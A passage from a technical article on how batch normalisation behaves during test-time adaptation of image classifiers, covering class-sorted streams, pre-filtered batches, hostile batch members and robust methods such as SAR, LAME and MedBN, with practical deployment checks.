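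*Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (2026) studies a similar case, in which each recording of muscle signals contains an unbalanced sequence of gestures. It blends old and new statistics and measures the error on the current session and on all the others, since statistics that suit one session may not suit another.

Vianna and colleagues tested the extreme case, batches of 500 uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images from a single class. Accuracy was 95.0% with running statistics and 19.9% with batch statistics.

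### Protecting the statistics from repetition

Vianna and colleagues' remedy, Hybrid-TTN, uses batch statistics only in channels that are not very sensitive to class. Before deployment, they run training images of one class at a time through the network and compute a distance for each channel:

d = (μ_class − μ_running)² + (σ_class − σ_running)²

In the earlier example, d is 20.9 for cats and 0.9 for dogs. At test time, the method adds up each channel's distances over the classes, weighted by how common each class seems to be. A first pass assumes that all classes are equally common, and a second uses the class proportions in the first pass's predictions. The channels with the highest totals keep their running statistics. The share of channels that do this rises from none in the first BN layer to all in the last, because classes become more distinct in later layers.

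These are the accuracies on single-class batches:

| Statistics | No corruption | Most severe corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Batch, all channels | 19.9% | 17.0% |
| Hybrid, channels chosen at random | 73.1% | 46.0% |
| Hybrid, equal class weights | 80.9% | 57.9% |
| Hybrid, predicted class weights | 87.0% | 63.0% |

Most of the recovery came from using fewer batch statistics in later layers, since choosing channels at random was enough to bring accuracy back to 73.1%. On clean images, even the full method was 8 points worse than leaving the network unchanged. On the most severely corrupted images it was 3.8 points better, but results varied by about 22 points.

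They also trained a classifier to detect fatty liver on ultrasound images from one centre and adapted it to images from another. Hybrid-TTN did better than running statistics when all the test images came from healthy patients. When all the images came from patients with fatty liver, it did better only after the researchers added severe noise. The batch was the whole test group, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with one patient at a time.

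NOTE has two parts. The first, instance-aware batch normalisation, corrects the running statistics separately for each image. If a channel has running mean μ̄ and running standard deviation σ̄, and the image's own mean over L positions is μ̃, the corrected mean is

μ = μ̄ + ψ(μ̃ − μ̄)

The function ψ moves the difference towards zero by 4σ̄/√L, or sets it to zero if it is smaller than that. With μ̄ = 0, σ̄ = 1 and 64 positions, this amount is 0.5, so an image with a mean of 0.3 is normalised with a mean of 0, and one with a mean of 2 is normalised with a mean of 1.5. The variance gets a similar correction.

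This part uses no other test images, so their order doesn't matter. On its own, it had an error of 24.6% on CIFAR-10-C in either order, compared with 42.3% for the ordinary network. Using batch statistics on shuffled images gave an error only 3 points lower. Correcting each image separately therefore gave most of the benefit of adaptation without making results depend on the batch. However, the network has to be trained with the new layer, and the correction can also hide outliers. An image whose activations average 6 would be normalised with a mean of 5.5, leaving a shift of only 0.5.

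The second part of NOTE updates the statistics, γ and β from a memory of 64 images, balanced across predicted classes. Once the memory is full, an image from a less common predicted class replaces a random image from the most common one. An image from the most common class can only replace another of the same class, and the chance of this falls as more images of that class arrive. If cats fill ten places and 200 images have been labelled as cats, the chance is 10/200, or 5%. Adding this part lowered the error on runs to 21.1%. Because of the memory, earlier images can also affect later results.

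More recent methods are also designed to stop a common class from dominating the statistics. *pFedBBN* (2025) keeps a separate mean and variance for each predicted class and gives every class equal weight. In the cat example, the mean would stay near 0.5 even in a batch of cats, if the predictions were correct and the system had already recorded the other classes. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) divides a mixed stream into groups and normalises each separately. *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) examines which inputs to keep in memory when a stream is redundant or unbalanced.

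All of these methods could mishandle outliers. Balancing by predicted class treats an outlier as a member of one of the known classes. Grouping similar inputs could cause a set of outliers to be normalised with its own statistics, which would re-centre them just as in a batch containing only outliers.

### Avoiding batch statistics altogether

LAME (Laplacian adjusted maximum-likelihood estimation) leaves the network fixed and corrects only its output probabilities. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, assume that images with similar features probably belong to the same class. If q_ik is the network's probability that image i belongs to class k, they repeatedly compute

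z_ik ∝ q_ik × exp(Σⱼ w_ij z_jk)

Here z is the corrected probability and w_ij measures how similar images i and j are. Suppose an image has probabilities of 0.45 for cat and 0.55 for dog, and three similar images, each with a weight of 1, have 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog. One step changes the first image's probabilities to 0.90 for cat and 0.10 for dog.

Boudiaf and colleagues tested this on one stream sorted by class and two that kept frames from the same video together. LAME raised accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on these three streams, and by up to 15 points on the sorted one. Across all seven test scenarios, including four in random order, average accuracy was 52.1% without adaptation, 49.3% with batch statistics and 55.7% with LAME.

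LAME relies on repetitive batches, the opposite of what batch statistics need. It made results slightly worse on Gong and colleagues' shuffled CIFAR streams, and *Distribution Alignment for Fully Test-Time Adaptation with Dynamic Online Data Streams* (2024) found that it did worse than no adaptation when repetition was mild. In the liver study, LAME's accuracy was near 100% for patients with fatty liver and 0% for healthy ones.

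LAME could also make outliers harder to detect. The correction favours assigning similar images to the same class, so the predictions for a run of similar outliers could all become more confident. An engineer can avoid this by computing the outlier score from the original probabilities, which LAME leaves unchanged.

Another way to avoid batch statistics is group or layer normalisation, which Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, compared with BN on repetitive streams. They drew 100 images at each of 1,000 steps and varied how strongly one class dominated each step. In the hardest test, the ImageNet-C images arrived strictly in class order. These are the average accuracies over 15 severe corruptions:

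| Network and normaliser | No adaptation | Tent | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch | 18.0% | 2.1% | 0.9% | not reported |
| ResNet-50, group | 30.6% | 22.0% | 31.6% | 37.2% |
| ViT-Base, layer | 29.9% | 47.3% | 49.9% | 58.0% |

Tent and EATA also change the network's weights, so the first row doesn't measure the harm from batch statistics alone. But the collapse might have happened without the weight updates. On Gong and colleagues' sorted ImageNet-C stream, using batch statistics without updating the weights gave 3.1% accuracy, the same as Tent.

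Tent still lowered accuracy when group normalisation replaced BN. Niu and colleagues found that the network could collapse and assign every image to the same class. Just before this happened, the gradients, which determine the size of each weight update, suddenly became very large.

Their method, SAR, has three safeguards. It skips images with entropy above 0.4 × ln 1000, or 2.76. For the rest, it minimises the highest entropy that a small change in the weights could produce:

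max E(x; Θ + ε), over all changes ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ 0.05

Here E is the entropy and Θ the weights. This favours weights where one bad update does little harm. SAR also restores the original weights if average entropy becomes unusually low. With group normalisation, skipping images raised accuracy from 24.6% to 31.7%, and the second safeguard raised it to 37.0%. SAR can still be poor at detecting outliers, as the earlier open-set results showed.

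A successor, SAR², does better on similar streams. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that, on ImageNet-R with unbalanced classes, SAR² raised accuracy from 40.8% to 48.4% with group normalisation and from 43.1% to 56.2% with layer normalisation. Tent with batch normalisation lowered it from 36.2% to 6.6%.

*The Batch Size Can Be One* (October 2026) presents OriTTA, a method that adapts a model to one image at a time. Before deployment, OriTTA calculates a target direction for each class from the classifier. It then moves selected features towards the direction for their predicted class. It keeps one input per predicted class in memory to limit how much the adaptation alters classes that are absent from the stream, and it resets the model if the predictions on those inputs suggest a collapse. At a batch size of one, OriTTA had the highest average accuracy in all sixteen combinations of network,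 protocol and stream order. Its results can still depend on earlier inputs, because the adaptation carries over.

### Batches that have already passed a filter

A filter can also make a batch unrepresentative. Suppose a channel follows N(0, 1) for in-distribution inputs, and a first filter passes only inputs above a cutoff a to a second detector. The mean and variance of the passed inputs are

mean = φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a))

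variance = 1 + a × mean − mean²

With a = 2, the mean is 2.37 and the standard deviation is 0.34. If the second detector uses batch statistics, an input at 2.1 becomes (2.1 − 2.37)/0.34, or about −0.8, which looks ordinary. Running statistics would leave it at 2.1.

If the second detector flags anything more than 2 from zero, it should flag every input in this batch. With batch statistics, it flags only inputs above 3.05, which are 5% of those the first filter selected. The second detector is meant to be another check, but BN has removed the feature that caused the first filter to select these inputs.

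If the second detector's channel has a correlation of ρ with the first detector's, selection moves the second channel's mean to 2.37ρ. The mean moves to 1.19 when ρ = 0.5 and doesn't move when the channels are unrelated and Gaussian.

The reverse can happen in a queue of flagged items. Suppose 10,000 inputs include 1,000 outliers that follow N(6, 1), and the same filter sends every input above 2 to a queue. The queue receives nearly all the outliers and about 205 false alarms. Its mean is 5.38 and its standard deviation is 1.64, so normalising with the queue's own statistics moves the average outlier to 0.4 and the average false alarm to −1.8. A second detector that flags normalised values more than 2 from zero would flag about 20% of the false alarms and only 0.4% of the outliers.

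That reversal could help reviewers find false alarms if they knew that most of the queue consisted of outliers, but it would be harmful if they treated the second score as confirmation of the first. Using running statistics avoids the confusion because it keeps the training data as the reference for both groups.

### Active learning, sorting and selected test sets

Active learning reduces labelling work by asking people to label only the inputs that seem most informative, often those on which the network has low confidence. If a network then trains on these inputs alone, BN's running statistics shift towards theirs. With PyTorch's default momentum, ten large batches from the first filter would move a running mean of 0 to 1.55 and a running standard deviation of 1 to 0.65. In evaluation mode, BN would then normalise an ordinary input of 0 to −2.4. Freezing the running statistics or including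 random inputs in each batch would reduce this problem.

Sorting inputs into batches by confidence makes comparisons between batches unreliable, even if the system keeps all the inputs. Suppose it sorts N(0, 1) inputs by a channel's value and splits them into ten equal batches. The highest batch starts at 1.28. BN maps an input just above that boundary to −1.15, but maps one just below it to 1.89 because that input is near the top of its own batch. BN therefore reverses the order of two almost identical inputs, although it preserves the order within each batch.

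A test set can have a similar bias if its creators chose the images using a model's errors. ImageNet-O consists of images of unfamiliar objects that a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to ImageNet classes, so it is unsurprising that the unadapted ResNet-50 in Li and Shelhamer's tests did slightly worse than guessing on the corrupted version.

This kind of selection can also make batch statistics look better than they are. Suppose the familiarity scores of all possible outliers follow N(0, 1) in both evaluation mode and training mode, with a correlation of 0.7 between the two. If researchers keep only the outliers with an evaluation-mode score above 2, their average score is 2.37 in evaluation mode but 1.66 in training mode. Training mode seems better at rejecting these outliers, although the two modes are equally good on outliers in general. A fair comparison also needs outliers chosen without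 using either mode's errors.

These conclusions about selection come from calculations for one or two Gaussian channels, not from measurements of working detectors. The calculations show the direction of the errors, but the size of the errors in a real queue depends on the network and the filter.

### Hostile members of a batch

A hostile user can affect other people's results if their inputs are in the same batch. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* by controlling some of the images in batches of 200. On ImageNet-C, controlling 10% of the batch raised the error on the untouched images from 47.8% to 79.0% when the network used batch statistics. On CIFAR-10-C, controlling 20% raised the error from 10.7% to 28.0%.

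They also tried to make the network assign one particular untouched image to a class of their choice. On ImageNet-C, this worked in 99.5% of trials when they controlled 5% of the batch. On CIFAR-10-C, it worked in 25.9% of trials with 5% and 92.8% with 20%. Adapting the weights as well gave only limited protection.

These are worst-case results, because Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the network's weights and could read the other images in the batch, which would be difficult in many services. They also measured classification, not outlier detection. An attacker could attack an outlier score in the same way, because the score uses activations that other images in the batch can change. In evaluation mode the other images cannot change these activations, although an attacker can still alter the image they submit.

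Wu and colleagues reduced the risk by giving running statistics a weight of 0.6 and using only running statistics in the last few BN layers. On ImageNet-C, this lowered the attack's success rate by about 50% with little loss of accuracy, but an attacker who controlled more images could still overcome the defence.

*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the batch mean with the median, which a minority of extreme values cannot shift far. If five activations are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, changing the 5 to 500 raises the mean from 3 to 102 but leaves the median at 3.

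The table shows how often an attack on one chosen CIFAR-10-C image succeeded, again in batches of 200:

| Share of the batch controlled | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.6% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 42.0% | 10.3% |
| 20% | 84.0% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 96.7% | 26.8% |
| 40% | 99.5% | 38.3% |

The median also limited general damage. With 10% of an ImageNet-C batch hostile, the error on the other images was 81.5% with the mean and 69.7% with the median. With no hostile images, the error was 66.6% with the mean and 69.6% with the median. The median therefore prevented almost all the harm from the attack, but raised the error by 3 points when there was no attack. On the two CIFAR datasets, this increase was less than one point.

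MedBN still calculates the variance by averaging squared distances, but it measures them from the median. In the example with five activations, the 500 raises the standard deviation to 222, so the other four values end up close to zero and almost indistinguishable. Park and colleagues also tried a median-based measure of spread, which gave a strong defence but lowered accuracy substantially.

The unprotected variance also limits how much MedBN can help outlier detection. In the earlier mixture with m = 6 and 10% outliers, replacing the mean with the median moves the centre of the outliers only from 2.62 to 2.78, whereas running statistics put it at 6. The median doesn't help with repetition either, because the median of a batch of cats is a typical cat's activation.

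Filtering by confidence is a weak defence against hostile images. Park and colleagues found that these images tended to have low entropy, which methods such as SoTTA use as a sign of reliability when filtering. When 20% of a batch was hostile, hostile images still made up at least 15% of those that passed the filters.

### Practical checks

A few simple tests can reveal whether a deployed system depends on its batches:

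1. Score the same input in different batches. An engineer can take 100 inputs and score each one alone, with random inputs, with inputs of one class and mostly with outliers. In evaluation mode, the scores should differ only by rounding. If they differ more, some part of the system uses the batch, and the engineer should count how many decisions change. Each run should start from a fresh copy of the network, since training mode can alter the running statistics.

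2. Shuffle the test data. Running the same inputs in their order of arrival and then in random order would expose a problem like the one on CIFAR-10-C, where the error was 73.4% in one order and 21.6% in the other. For outlier detection, the test should also compare pure batches with mixed ones. A system that passes only when shuffled is not ready for a repetitive stream.

3. Fix a reference batch, as suggested earlier for a hospital's new scanner. It should cover the expected classes and patients, because a reference batch of cats would remove the same evidence from every later cat. It also needs replacing when the scanner or camera changes.

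4. Log the make-up of each batch. Useful records include the inputs and their order, the BN mode, the software version, any earlier filter, the predicted classes and the share flagged as outliers. The distance between the batch statistics and the running ones can help to identify unusual batches. With these records, an engineer can rerun a disputed decision with the same companions.

5. Label a small random sample regularly. In Boudiaf and colleagues' tests on class-sorted streams, entropy fell both when adaptation worked and when the network was collapsing, so the entropy curves did not show which was happening. Only accuracy on labelled images did.
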